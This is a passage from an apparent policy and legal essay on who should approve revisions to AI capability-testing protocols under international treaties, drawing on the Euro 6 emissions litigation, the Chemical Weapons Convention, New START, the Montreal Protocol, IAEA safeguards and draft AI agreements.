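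In 2007, EU legislators limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard, down from 180 under Euro 5. They allowed the Commission to set the test procedures, provided that it changed only "non-essential elements" of the law. They also required the Commission to update the tests if these no longer reflected real driving.

At first, cars had to pass only a laboratory test. In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of breaking emissions rules, and the company admitted to installing software that recognised a laboratory test and turned on the pollution controls for it. The Commission then added a road test, with portable instruments attached to the car. But it gave the road test a higher limit, which it calculated by multiplying the old one by a "conformity factor":

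road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km.

The factor was 2.1 for a transitional period, which gave 168 mg/km, and 1.5 after that, which gave 120 mg/km. The Commission said that the factor included 0.5 for errors in the portable instruments and, in the transitional period, another 0.6 for differences between routes.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the new limits. The cities restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, and they feared they would have to admit any new car that passed the road test, even one that emitted twice the Euro 6 limit. The Commission replied with a version of the text test, arguing that the law still set the limit at 80 and that this limit still applied in the laboratory.

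In December 2018 the court ruled for the cities. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) summarises its reasons. The limit was an essential element of the 2007 law, and the law required cars to meet it in real driving, which included the road test. The Commission therefore had no power to apply a higher limit in that test. In the full judgment, the court accepted that the text of the law had not changed, but held that applying other figures was unlawful for that very reason. It also noted that the legislators had expressly allowed the Commission to recalibrate the limits for soot particles, but not those for nitrogen oxides.

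The court distinguished between correcting a reading and multiplying the limit. If an instrument is known to read 5% too high, a tester can reduce the reading by that amount and compare the result with 80. The test can still show whether the car complies after a reasonably small correction, but not with a 50% allowance. With an error that large, a reading of 120 could come from a car that emits 80, 120 or 160. The usual remedy for differences between routes is a more representative route or more tests, not a 60% allowance.

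The court annulled only the two conformity factors, but kept them in force for up to 12 months so that the EU could replace them. It left the road test in place, including the rules on how to run it.

This case gives only limited support to an AI committee that wants to make its tests harder. The road test was far more demanding than the laboratory one, and later measurements showed that almost all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels were well over the limit on the road. The court annulled only the relaxed limits and left the test in place, but nobody had asked it to annul the test, so it never had to consider a carmaker's objections to it. The 2007 law also applied to real driving from the start, much as an ability clause applies to whatever a model can do. If the legislators had limited cars to 80 mg/km "in the laboratory test", moving the test to the road would have been much harder to defend.

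The judgment also complicates raising a pass mark to make up for a harder test. American law requires this for refrigerators, and the Commission did something similar, though much more crudely, when it introduced a tougher test with a higher limit. The judgment and the American rule are consistent if a refrigerator standard means a result on a particular test, while the Euro 6 limit applied on the road regardless of test results. On that reasoning, a committee that raised the pass mark from 50% to 63.5% to keep existing models lawful might exceed its powers under an ability clause, while under a score clause it might exceed them by leaving the mark at 50%.

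### What the appeal left of the judgment

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. They argued that the road test could not have weakened the law, because every car still had to pass the laboratory test. Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, advised the higher court to reject this argument. (An advocate general gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion.) Bobek accepted that the new rules had probably improved matters in practice, since so many cars had been breaking the limit. But he said the new rules should be compared with what the law had required, which was full compliance with 80 mg/km.

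The opinion also explains how a technical detail can become substantive. On its own, a conformity factor is a non-essential part of a test. But Bobek concluded that a test so lenient that the limit becomes impossible to check, or that cars exceed it unpunished, could amount to an "indirect or surreptitious amendment". He also rejected Germany's argument that the Commission deserved wide discretion in deciding which elements were essential, because that is a legal question for the courts.

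In January 2022 the higher court set the judgment aside for a different reason. EU law lets a city challenge such a regulation only if it directly affects the city's legal position, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains. The car rules governed the sale and registration of vehicles and did not stop cities from restricting traffic, so the three cities had no right to sue. The ruling still helped them by making clear that local governments can adopt low-emission zones without breaching the rules on road tests, as Climate Case Chart notes in its summary of the case.

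The higher court set aside the General Court's judgment, including the annulment of the 168 and 120 limits, without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The General Court's reasoning on that point therefore has no binding force, but the higher court did not reject it, and the advocate general had endorsed it. A drafter can borrow the argument but shouldn't present it as settled law.

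The judges' reasoning also applies imperfectly to AI. They could separate the limit from the method because a milligram, unlike a pass mark, doesn't depend on how the test is run. The effort behind an AI score may be as essential as the number, so a committee may change the limit even if it keeps the number the same.

### Changes that states could have foreseen

The foreseeability test builds on the engineer's argument that states accepted the risk of better testing when they signed. Any state could have asked for a cap on the testers' effort, and a state that didn't ask for one can't call a foreseeable improvement a new obligation.

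The International Court of Justice has used similar reasoning. In 2009 it held that Costa Rica's right to navigate a river for commerce, under an 1858 treaty with Nicaragua, covered boats carrying tourists. It reasoned that when states use a general term in a treaty meant to last, they must normally have expected its meaning to develop. "Able to carry out a serious cyberattack" would be a similar term, since what counts as able or serious is bound to change with the technology.

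Whether a change was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Nearly everyone would have expected "better elicitation", but far fewer would have expected a larger token budget to lengthen the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks sevenfold. Almost any revision can look foreseeable if a committee describes it vaguely enough, or surprising if a government quotes the exact numbers.

Foreseeing a change is also different from agreeing to it. A state might expect others to want a lower pass mark one day, and join only because the treaty requires its consent to any such change. Carmakers and governments had plenty of warning about the road test. Tatì (2020), in *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*, traces the plan for phasing in the test to a 2012 proposal, and a regulation from March 2016 already provided for conformity factors without giving their values. The General Court did not think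 this helped the Commission, because the Commission could not extend its own powers by issuing an earlier regulation.

### Consent given in advance

States may have already agreed to later updates. If a treaty requires its technical body to "keep the testing methods up to date", and a parliament approves the treaty with that clause, the state has consented to those updates in advance. Two companies that sign an arbitration agreement likewise accept the arbitrator's decision before they know what it will be. A government that objects to each update it dislikes is trying to take back a promise. Without some consent in advance, no AI protocol could keep pace with the models it tests.

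This test has an advantage over the others because it covers the committee's legal power. Even a sensible, foreseeable revision that harms no existing model can be invalid if nobody gave the committee authority to make it.

However, states that accept a clause consent only to what it covers. "Testing methods" clearly includes the software that runs the model. It is less clear whether the term includes extra training, which alters the model, or a new reference actor, which changes whom the test represents. To apply the delegation test, a lawyer therefore has to interpret the clause, and will probably end up using the other tests too, by asking whether the change affects an essential element and what the states expected.

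The committee's power to amend must also have a limit. If a treaty allowed it to amend the annexes "in any way", a literal reading would let it set the pass mark at zero and ban every model. It is hard to believe any parliament knowingly approved that. The more a delegated power lets a committee change, the less a state could have known about what it was accepting, and the weaker the claim that it consented to a particular result.

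Failing to object to a use of delegated power does not expand that power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, could both have blocked the conformity factors, but neither did. The General Court still held that the Commission had no power to set them.

### Interpreting a treaty and amending it

A committee might say that it has only interpreted the word "able". That matters because states can agree on an interpretation without ratifying anything. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Interpreters must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement.

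Amendment has stricter requirements. Articles 39 and 40 require the parties' agreement and, unless the treaty provides otherwise, every party must be told of a proposal and may take part in negotiating it. An amendment normally applies from the day it takes effect, while an interpretation states what the treaty meant all along. Under a new interpretation, a model that scored 48% last year could therefore turn out to have been unlawful from its release.

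The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, adopted conclusions in 2018 that if all the parties to a treaty agree on how to apply it, they are presumed to be interpreting it, not amending it. It added that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice alone "has not been generally recognized". This gives states a good deal of freedom to develop a treaty informally, as long as they all agree.

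A technical body has much less freedom, because its members are not the parties. The conclusions deal separately with bodies of experts who serve in a personal capacity. Their statements can lead governments to agree on an interpretation, but a government's silence does not by itself count as acceptance. If an AI committee announced that "able" means "able within ten attempts" and no government replied, the committee could not treat that silence as agreement.

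Even a large majority of governments may not be enough to establish an agreed interpretation of a treaty. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. It relied partly on resolutions by the convention's member states, sitting as the International Whaling Commission, that discouraged killing whales if researchers could get the data in other ways. In 2014, the court refused to treat those resolutions as an agreed interpretation, because many had passed without the support of every party and, in particular, without Japan's. Japan still lost, because the court found that the programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims and that the permits were therefore not for research. The court also held that Japan had a duty to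 give the resolutions due regard.

If an assembly of AI treaty members voted 60 to 3 for a broader reading of "able", the three could argue that the vote had not settled what the treaty meant. If the treaty made such votes binding, the three would be bound because the treaty gave the assembly that power, whether or not the vote counted as an interpretation.

An interpretation also has to be a reasonable reading of the text. "Able to carry out an attack" can reasonably mean "able within ten attempts", because the text doesn't specify a number of attempts. If the text says 50%, a committee that wants 40% has to ask for an amendment or find an express power to change the number, however good its reasons for the lower figure.

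### Four revisions under the five tests

The tests are easier to compare using an example. Suppose a treaty prohibits releasing any model that two computer science graduates with $100,000 could use to carry out a serious cyberattack. The annex sets the 50% pass mark, a separate protocol contains the tasks and methods, and the technical body has the power to "keep the testing methods up to date". The committee is considering four revisions. One would raise the computing budget tenfold, from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 25 million. If each doubling adds four percentage points, the opening model's score would rise from 48% to about 61%.

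| Test | Repaired tasks | Tenfold computing budget | Added training | Lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Procedural | Procedural | Procedural | Substantive |
| Model status | Substantive if any model crosses the line | Substantive, since the opening model crosses it | Substantive if any model crosses the line | Substantive if any model scores between the old and new marks |
| Essential element | Procedural | Procedural if the graduates could afford it | Procedural only if the graduates could do the same training | Substantive |
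| Foreseeability | Procedural | Probably procedural | Disputed, and depends on what was common practice at signature | Substantive, since states expected new methods, not a new limit |
| Delegation | Procedural | Probably procedural, as a testing method | Disputed, since training alters the model | Substantive |

The changes in the two outer columns are fairly easy to classify. A repair can count as substantive only under the status test, and then for the wrong reason. A lower pass mark is substantive under four of the five tests, whatever the models score, and usually under the fifth.

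Whether the larger computing budget is a procedural or substantive change depends on whether the graduates can afford it. If cost is proportional to the token cap, the AI Security Institute's average of $10 a run falls to about $5 at 25 million tokens, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $5,000, which the graduates can easily afford. Another tenfold increase would bring the total to $50,000, still within their means. A third would bring it to $500,000, and the test would then represent someone much richer than the person in the treaty. Only the third revision changes the limit, even though the committee could describe all three in the same words.

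Whether adding training to the protocol is a procedural or substantive change depends mostly on access to the model. If the weights are public, testers who train the model within the graduates' budget are still measuring the danger that the treaty describes. If the graduates couldn't train the model, the revision may prohibit something new.

A legal adviser would do best to start with delegation, because if the committee lacks the power to make a revision, passing the other tests won't make it valid. If the delegating clause is ambiguous, the essential-element test is the best guide to its scope, provided the treaty has a reference actor. If it doesn't, it would be safer to treat any large increase in effort as substantive.

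### Revisions that loosen the limit

The conformity factors loosened a limit, whereas most of the AI revisions considered so far tighten one. A looser limit can arguably be judged more leniently, because it can't put any model in breach. If consent is meant to protect states from obligations they never accepted, a committee seems to need less of it to remove obligations.

Under a treaty, each state gives up certain models because the others do too. If a committee raises the threshold for a ban from 50% to 60%, a model that scores 55% becomes lawful everywhere, including in countries whose governments joined mainly to keep such models away from their banks. Those governments have lost part of what they bargained for, and they haven't consented to the change any more than a developer's government consents to a stricter test.

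Article 41 of the Vienna Convention leads to a similar conclusion. It lets some parties change a treaty among themselves only if, among other conditions, the others keep all their rights under it. A group of states could probably agree to test their own companies' models more strictly than the treaty requires, but could hardly agree to test them less strictly, because every other party would lose protection.

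The people who lose from a looser limit are also less likely to complain. A stricter test hurts a few companies, which will notice at once and tell their governments, while a looser one puts a small extra risk on many people, most of whom will never hear of it. Three cities in Europe did challenge a looser limit, but the courts eventually ruled that they had no right to bring the case. Bobek had warned that if only the regulated industry can challenge a rule, regulators have an incentive to write rules that the industry likes.

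Mistakes are also harder to undo when a revision loosens the limit. If a committee wrongly permits a model and the developer publishes the weights, nobody can get them back, whereas a developer whose model is wrongly banned loses sales only until somebody corrects the error. So a revision that loosens the limit should face the same tests as one that tightens it, and the argument for asking the states in doubtful cases is stronger.

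A revision can lower scores without loosening the red line. Fixing a faulty task that let models pass without the relevant skill may put some of those models back below the line, but it is only a repair, unlike replacing saturated tasks with harder ones.

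## Match each kind of change to the body that must approve it

Classifying a revision as procedural or substantive doesn't settle who has to approve it. Some treaties let their members tighten a limit by vote, without ratification, yet require a full amendment to change a minor rule about inspections. The treaties' drafters considered how technical each change would be, but they also seem to have considered which changes states would refuse to be outvoted on.

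### The fast route in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 members, is probably the best model for an AI treaty with a testing annex. Its articles ban chemical weapons, while its annexes list particular chemicals and explain how inspectors check factories and stockpiles. All the members meet in a Conference, which elects 41 of them to an Executive Council. A Director-General runs the permanent staff.

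The convention has a slow route for amendments and a fast one for changes to the annexes. Under the slow route, described in *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the members must first support considering the proposal. At a special conference, a majority of all members must vote for it, and none may vote against it. The amendment binds all members once every state that voted for it has ratified it, so a state that abstains can be bound without its parliament's approval.

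The fast route is for annex changes that concern only matters "of an administrative or technical nature". It works as follows:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates all its possible consequences for the convention and reports them to the members.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council considers whether it really is administrative or technical and recommends that members adopt or reject it.
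4. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If even one member objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

If the Council uses all its time, this takes about a year even when nobody objects. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, members took about 20 months to add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists of chemicals, from the first proposal in October 2018 until the change took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty could copy the sequence but would need much shorter periods.

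A single objection moves the decision on a change to the Conference, where members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours so that they can try again, and then two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the change despite the objection. Somebody will often object. If each of 50 members independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Letting any member veto a change would then block nearly two-thirds of changes, even though almost every government supported each one.

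The Council and the Conference, not the staff, decide whether a proposal is technical. The Director-General reports on the proposal's consequences, and the Council makes a first judgement. If anyone objects, the Conference decides. It does so "as a matter of substance", which means by a two-thirds majority, so even a change that is technical enough for the fast route can need that majority.

Under Article VIII(18), the Conference decides questions of procedure by simple majority and questions of substance by two-thirds. If members disagree about which kind a question is, it counts as one of substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise. A simple majority therefore can't win a vote by first declaring the question procedural.

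The article covers only voting in the Conference, but an AI treaty could apply the same default to the choice of route. If members disagreed about whether going from one attempt per task to ten was a technical change, the revision would take the slower route unless two-thirds of them voted for the faster one. This would protect states from a committee that called everything technical, but it would also let a minority of more than a third slow down every revision, which would take 21 votes in a treaty with 60 members all voting.

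### Chemical lists and surprise inspections

In addition to the "administrative or technical" test, the convention specifies which parts of the annexes are always changed through the fast route and which never are.

Every change to the lists of chemicals takes the fast route, even though listing a chemical can have serious consequences. Companies may have to declare how much they make and let inspectors in, and the convention restricts production and trade of the most dangerous chemicals. But the main ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, so listing a chemical doesn't change what counts as a chemical weapon.

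The rules on challenge inspections can never be changed by the fast route. In a challenge inspection, one member suspects a violation at a site in another member's territory and demands that inspectors visit at short notice. The rules limit an inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Even a seemingly administrative change, such as raising that limit to 96 hours, would need a full amendment, which any member could block. Changing the general rules on confidential information or the measures that protect sensitive sites during inspections would also need a full amendment.

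The likely reason is that governments could accept losing a vote about a chemical but not one about who may enter a military base. In an AI treaty, the test tasks resemble the chemical lists, because experts will have to update them often. Testers' access to the model is closer to a challenge inspection, because testers with a copy of the model's weights could leak them, and the company could then lose most of the model's value. A government might therefore let experts choose the test tasks but insist on its own consent before they could ask for the weights.

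### The counting rule in New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It let a joint commission change the treaty's Protocol without a formal amendment if the changes did "not affect substantive rights or obligations" (U.S. Department of State, *New START*, 2010). Both countries had ratified the Protocol together with the main treaty, and, according to an official U.S. Government account, both documents contain the basic rights and obligations. A lawyer therefore had to look at what a Protocol change would do to tell whether the commission could make it without a formal amendment.

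The commission needed the agreement of both governments, so neither could be outvoted. The condition mainly protected the two parliaments, because without it officials from Washington and Moscow could have agreed to alter duties that the US Senate and the Russian parliament had approved. Consent to a treaty change thus has two parts, the government's and the parliament's, and an amendment procedure can require one without the other.

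For example, the two governments settled the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) by themselves. It dealt with how much of the data that missiles transmit during test flights each side would give the other, which the treaty had expressly left for them to agree on later.

The United States and Russia could not change the way New START counted warheads so easily. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads "as counted in accordance with Article III", and Article III counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Suppose a country had 50 deployed heavy bombers and 1,450 warheads on deployed missiles. Its total would be 1,500, which is within the limit. If each bomber counted as ten warheads instead, the total would be 1,950, and the country would be in breach without having built anything.

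The drafters put this counting rule in the main treaty, next to the limit. The commission had power only over the Protocol, so changing the rule would have required an amendment and ratification. The same reasoning supports keeping the number of attempts next to the pass mark in an AI treaty with a score clause, because allowing ten attempts instead of one can put an unchanged model in breach in much the same way.

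### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members change the limit itself without ratification. They can "adjust" the cuts it requires for any chemical it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that includes a majority of both the developing countries and the others. The adjustment then binds every member, normally after six months. To cover a new chemical, members must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

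The members used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990. The original treaty had required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the century. An adjustment replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000 and took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. An amendment from the same meeting added other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It took effect in August 1992, about 25 months after the meeting, and only for the states that had ratified it.

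Going from a 50% cut to a complete ban is a substantive change, but states didn't have to ratify it because they had already agreed to be bound by such decisions and knew from the start which chemicals were covered. An AI treaty could similarly let a two-thirds vote lower the pass mark for hacking from 50% to 40%, but require ratification to add a red line on manipulation. A parliament that approved the treaty would know that members might later tighten the limit on hacking, but not by how much.

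The comparison is less helpful for harder tests. Members of the Montreal Protocol vote openly on the size of a cut, so every government can see what it is agreeing to. A government that voted for "improved elicitation" might not know that it was also voting to ban four models, unless it had read the bridge study.

### New safeguards at the IAEA

In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to work out the limits of its authority. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were regularly checking the material Iraq had declared. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a review its staff planned to finish in two years.

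The International Atomic Energy Agency divided its new safeguards measures into two parts. Part 1 contained measures the agency could take under its existing agreements with states, and it began to carry them out. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority. These went into a model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997 and which each state could then decide whether to accept.

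Inspectors can wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared activities. This technique belonged to Part 1 in places that inspectors already had the right to enter, and to Part 2 everywhere else. Although it was much more sensitive than older techniques, states had to give new consent only where it required new access.

An AI committee could classify many elicitation methods in the same way. If a developer already lets testers send the model unlimited requests, they can use a better prompt or new agent software without more access. But fine-tuning the model, or testing a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, may require access that the state never agreed to give.

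Access can't be the only criterion, though, because testers could go from ten attempts per task to 10,000 through the same connection and might then be testing for an attacker much richer than the one in the treaty. The committee would have to show that a new method fits both the access states have granted and the means of the reference actor.

The IAEA's experience also shows the drawback of asking each state separately. About 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, but the holdouts can include the countries that worry inspectors most. Iran signed one in 2003 and had not ratified it two decades later.

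### How draft AI agreements divide the power

The most detailed draft agreements on AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what the trained systems can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict this before training.

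A technical body would propose changes to definitions and safeguards. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the two leading countries, would oversee the body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's Director-General could change the computing thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

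If the Director-General lowered the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations after discovering that much smaller training runs had become dangerous, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10²³ would have to stop immediately. If its government vetoed the change, the run would be lawful again on day 31. The emergency power therefore gives the two countries a month to negotiate, which could be enough to prevent a disaster but gives little protection against a government determined to help its own company. People would be better protected if an emergency change stayed in force until both countries agreed to cancel it. But that rule would let an official whom only one country still supported keep a limit in place indefinitely, and it seems unlikely that either government would sign it.

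The draft restricts changes to test methods much less than changes to thresholds. The technical body would choose how to test models and could update its methods. Scher and colleagues mention that someone might discover new prompts that make an old AI perform much better on an important test. Since the tests would only inform decisions about the thresholds, a higher score would not by itself put anyone in breach. This avoids most of the problem in the opening case.

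The technical body could also order a pause in any monitored training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft doesn't define "worrisome" with a score, so a better test prompt could lead to a pause even if nobody had changed a threshold. The two leading countries could veto the order, but the country hosting the training could not, unless it was one of them.

Countries outside the Council would have little say in anything else either. They could recommend amendments, but only the Council's members would have to agree for these to take effect. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the Council might never have members other than the United States and China. Other states would have no vote on technical changes or amendments, so the distinction would make no difference to them. The drafters want as few states as possible involved in changing the agreement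 so that it can respond quickly. This largely removes the risk of holdouts, but it means asking most countries to accept whatever two others decide.

An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more states a vote. Its 15-member Council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most matters by simple majority. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power. But only ten members need to attend a meeting, so six votes could make an emergency change permanent for every country in the treaty, including permanent members of the Security Council that voted against it.

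The revision clause, *Article XIV*, lets a majority of the Council change definitions and "implementation methods". Changes to the purposes of the articles or to the voting rules need an amendment that every member accepts. A testing protocol would probably count as an implementation method, and so might a new reference actor or a much larger computing budget, since neither alters a stated purpose. Requiring unanimity for changes of purpose therefore protects very little, because the purpose of an AI article would still be to prevent dangerous cyberattacks whether the pass mark was 50% or 5%.

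Under the same clause, a proposal that the Council recommends counts as approved unless a member rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats silence as approval only for annex changes, but the wording here seems to cover amendments too. A government that missed the deadline could therefore end up agreeing to a new purpose for the treaty. The drafters acknowledge that they aren't experts in international law, and a treaty lawyer would probably correct this.

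Most newer work leaves the issue open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four set limits, all on computing power, and the highest limit on a training run is a thousand times the lowest. The other four focus on verification and set no limit. Because none of the limits is a test score, these proposals give a drafter almost no guidance on who should approve a harder test.

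Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the related problem of who decides when to relax a limit. One option is a council of experts that would estimate the risk of catastrophe and end the restrictions when it was low enough. Finke expects governments to resist this because they might weigh unemployment against the danger from rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. Governments might more readily accept a council that answered narrower questions they had chosen themselves. The same reasoning favours asking a testing committee whether a task is faulty, or what an attacker with $100,000 could do, but not whether a model is too dangerous to release.

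Approval time matters most for agreements that set their limit at a level of ability. One such plan, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause development when AI reaches the level of top human experts, projected for 2035. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that such an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If a country would have six months to respond, a revised test that took a year to approve would arrive too late to warn it.

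### A route for each part of the testing protocol

The table below applies these precedents to the earlier treaty whose reference actor is two computer science graduates with $100,000. Suppose it has four routes for changes:

- Technical body: the experts decide by themselves and publish the change.
- Objection: the change takes effect unless a member objects within a set time, in which case all members vote and two-thirds can adopt it.
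- Vote: two-thirds of the members voting must support the change, and silence doesn't count as support.
- Ratification: each state must approve the change at home before it is bound.

| Change | Route | Case for this route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty task | Technical body | It restores the test that states approved | The experts might look only for faults that lower scores, or only for those that raise them |
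| Replace leaked or saturated tasks | Technical body if the new tasks are equally hard, otherwise a vote | Waiting would leave useless tasks in the test | With few models to test, equal difficulty is hard to prove |
| Use new prompts, tools or agent software | Technical body | The graduates can use any public tool, and tools change within months | One change can raise a score enormously |
| Allow more computing or attempts, within the graduates' means | Objection | Testers are catching up with the attacker, but experts can misjudge what the attacker could do | A model may become unlawful because governments stayed silent |
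| Add training, within the graduates' means and the testers' existing access | Objection | The graduates could train the model too | Training may teach a skill as well as reveal one |
| Require new access to a model or its weights | Ratification | A leak could cost a company its most valuable secret | Holdouts can keep their models from being tested properly |
| Raise the pass mark to offset a harder test | Vote | Several reasonable methods give different marks | Known dangers may stay lawful |
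| Move the pass mark or the required confidence for any other reason | Ratification, or a vote if the treaty expressly allows it | It changes what states agreed to prohibit | Ratification is slow, and a vote bypasses parliaments |
| Update the estimate of what the graduates can do with their money | Objection | It is a question of fact that experts can study | A new estimate can permit much more testing effort |
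| Choose a different reference actor, or test beyond the graduates' means | Ratification | The treaty would then guard against a different danger | The old actor may soon be out of date |
| Add a new red line | Ratification | No state has accepted the obligation | The slowest states can delay protection for years |

The rows on computing and attempts are the hardest to settle, and the opening case falls under them. If the graduates could retry without alerting their target, ten attempts measure the danger described in the treaty better than one, and the experts have a good argument for deciding alone. But if they are wrong about the graduates' ability to retry, the change would ban a lawful product. The objection route lets the developer's government argue that real hackers get only one try.

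Suppose that government objects and the treaty's 60 members vote 45 to 15 for the revision. The revision passes with more than two-thirds of the vote, so the objection only delays it. If the vote is 35 to 25, the old protocol stays in force, and the committee needs better evidence about what hackers can do. A government with one large AI company can't block a revision on its own to protect that company, though a group of such governments might.

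The approval route also has to be fast enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that one proposed treaty would have its members review their computing threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want to revise such thresholds every couple of months. The periods in the Chemical Weapons Convention are short enough for yearly reviews but too long for revisions every couple of months. Cutting the objection period from 90 days to 30 would help, although small ministries would have less time to find someone who understood the revision. An emergency power like MIRI's could be used for faster changes if it were limited to making tests stricter, since a model whose weights were released under a looser test can't be recalled when that test lapses after 30 days.

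### The cost of holdouts

Ratification gives each state the most control over its own obligations, but a state that doesn't ratify can leave everyone else exposed. If 58 of the 60 members ratify a stricter test, a developer can still release its model from one of the other two, and people anywhere can download it. The 58 states have then restricted their own companies for very little extra safety.

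The delay can be long even when most governments agree. New START involved only two countries, and both presidents had signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the US Senate held more than 20 hearings before approving it by 71 votes to 26, and both chambers of the Russian parliament also had to approve it. The treaty took effect ten months after the signing, which would be slow for revising an AI test, even though it is quick for an arms control treaty.

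Parliaments can also use one agreement to bargain over another. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* recounts that in 2000 the Russian parliament refused to let the START II arms treaty take effect until the United States ratified separate agreements on missile defence. START II never took effect. A parliament with no objection to an AI testing protocol's test could hold up the protocol in the same way, perhaps to get export controls on chips lifted.

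These drawbacks of ratification are the best argument for requiring it for only a few kinds of change. The argument is weaker for a new red line or for access to weights, because a government that felt forced to accept either might refuse to cooperate or leave the treaty.

### The cost of bypassing parliaments

Votes and silent approval keep holdouts from blocking a change, but they let officials accept duties that no parliament has considered. A company may then have to withdraw a model under a rule that its national legislators never debated and can't change. The next government may also feel less bound by a rule that its predecessor accepted by saying nothing.

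National courts might not enforce such a change either. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit considered a decision by the members of the Montreal Protocol about how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the United States could exempt from a ban. The court declined to treat the decision as law that American courts could enforce, partly because doing so might have let an international body make US law without Congress. The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments to the main limits, but similar reasoning could apply to any treaty that relies on later decisions by its members. An AI test might bind the United States internationally while an American developer remained free under domestic law to ignore it.

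This objection is strongest for changes to the pass mark and weakest for repairs to faulty tasks, since few legislators would want to debate corrections as minor as moving a misplaced file. It also depends on how much the parliament knew when it approved the treaty. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are easier to defend than an open power to revise "implementation methods", because legislators knew which chemicals the members could restrict further.

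An outvoted state can usually leave, which gives it some protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can withdraw with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Annex changes normally take effect after 180 days, so in principle the member could leave before a new rule applied to it. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on how quickly a rival outside the treaty could build a large data centre. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, so a state could be bound for most of a year by a threshold it opposed. It would also have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips in order to leave.

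### When the route depends on the type of clause

If the treaty used a score clause instead, several of these changes would need approval from a different body, because the effort behind the score would be part of the limit, as the counting rule was in New START. Allowing more attempts or computing would then require ratification, or a vote if the treaty expressly allowed one, even if real hackers could easily make the same effort. Only the repairs would clearly stay with the technical body.

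If an ability clause names no reference actor, the approval route can't depend on the attacker's means, so every large increase in testing effort should go to a vote. The treaty could define "large" by the number of models that change status in a bridge study, but that number should only determine who reviews the revision, not whether it is justified.

A single revision may also contain changes from several rows. If a committee repairs three tasks, allows ten attempts and asks for access to weights, members should be able to approve the repairs without waiting for parliaments to consider the access. If the committee can't separate the parts, for example because the new attempts work only with the new access, the whole revision should follow the slowest approval route that any part requires. Otherwise a committee could rush through a controversial change by attaching it to a repair that everyone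 wants.

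## Disputes over classification and changes that nobody declared

A revision's summary can obscure a controversial change even when the change isn't bundled with a popular fix. Whoever drafts the revision usually also writes the summary, and may use words like "clarify" and "update" sincerely, for convenience, or both. Governments have argued over such labels for decades, and AI companies now face similar complaints when they revise their safety policies.

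### Missile defence tests and the ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons the two countries aimed at each other. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, as long as neither country made them capable of stopping strategic missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define "strategic missile" or "ABM mode".

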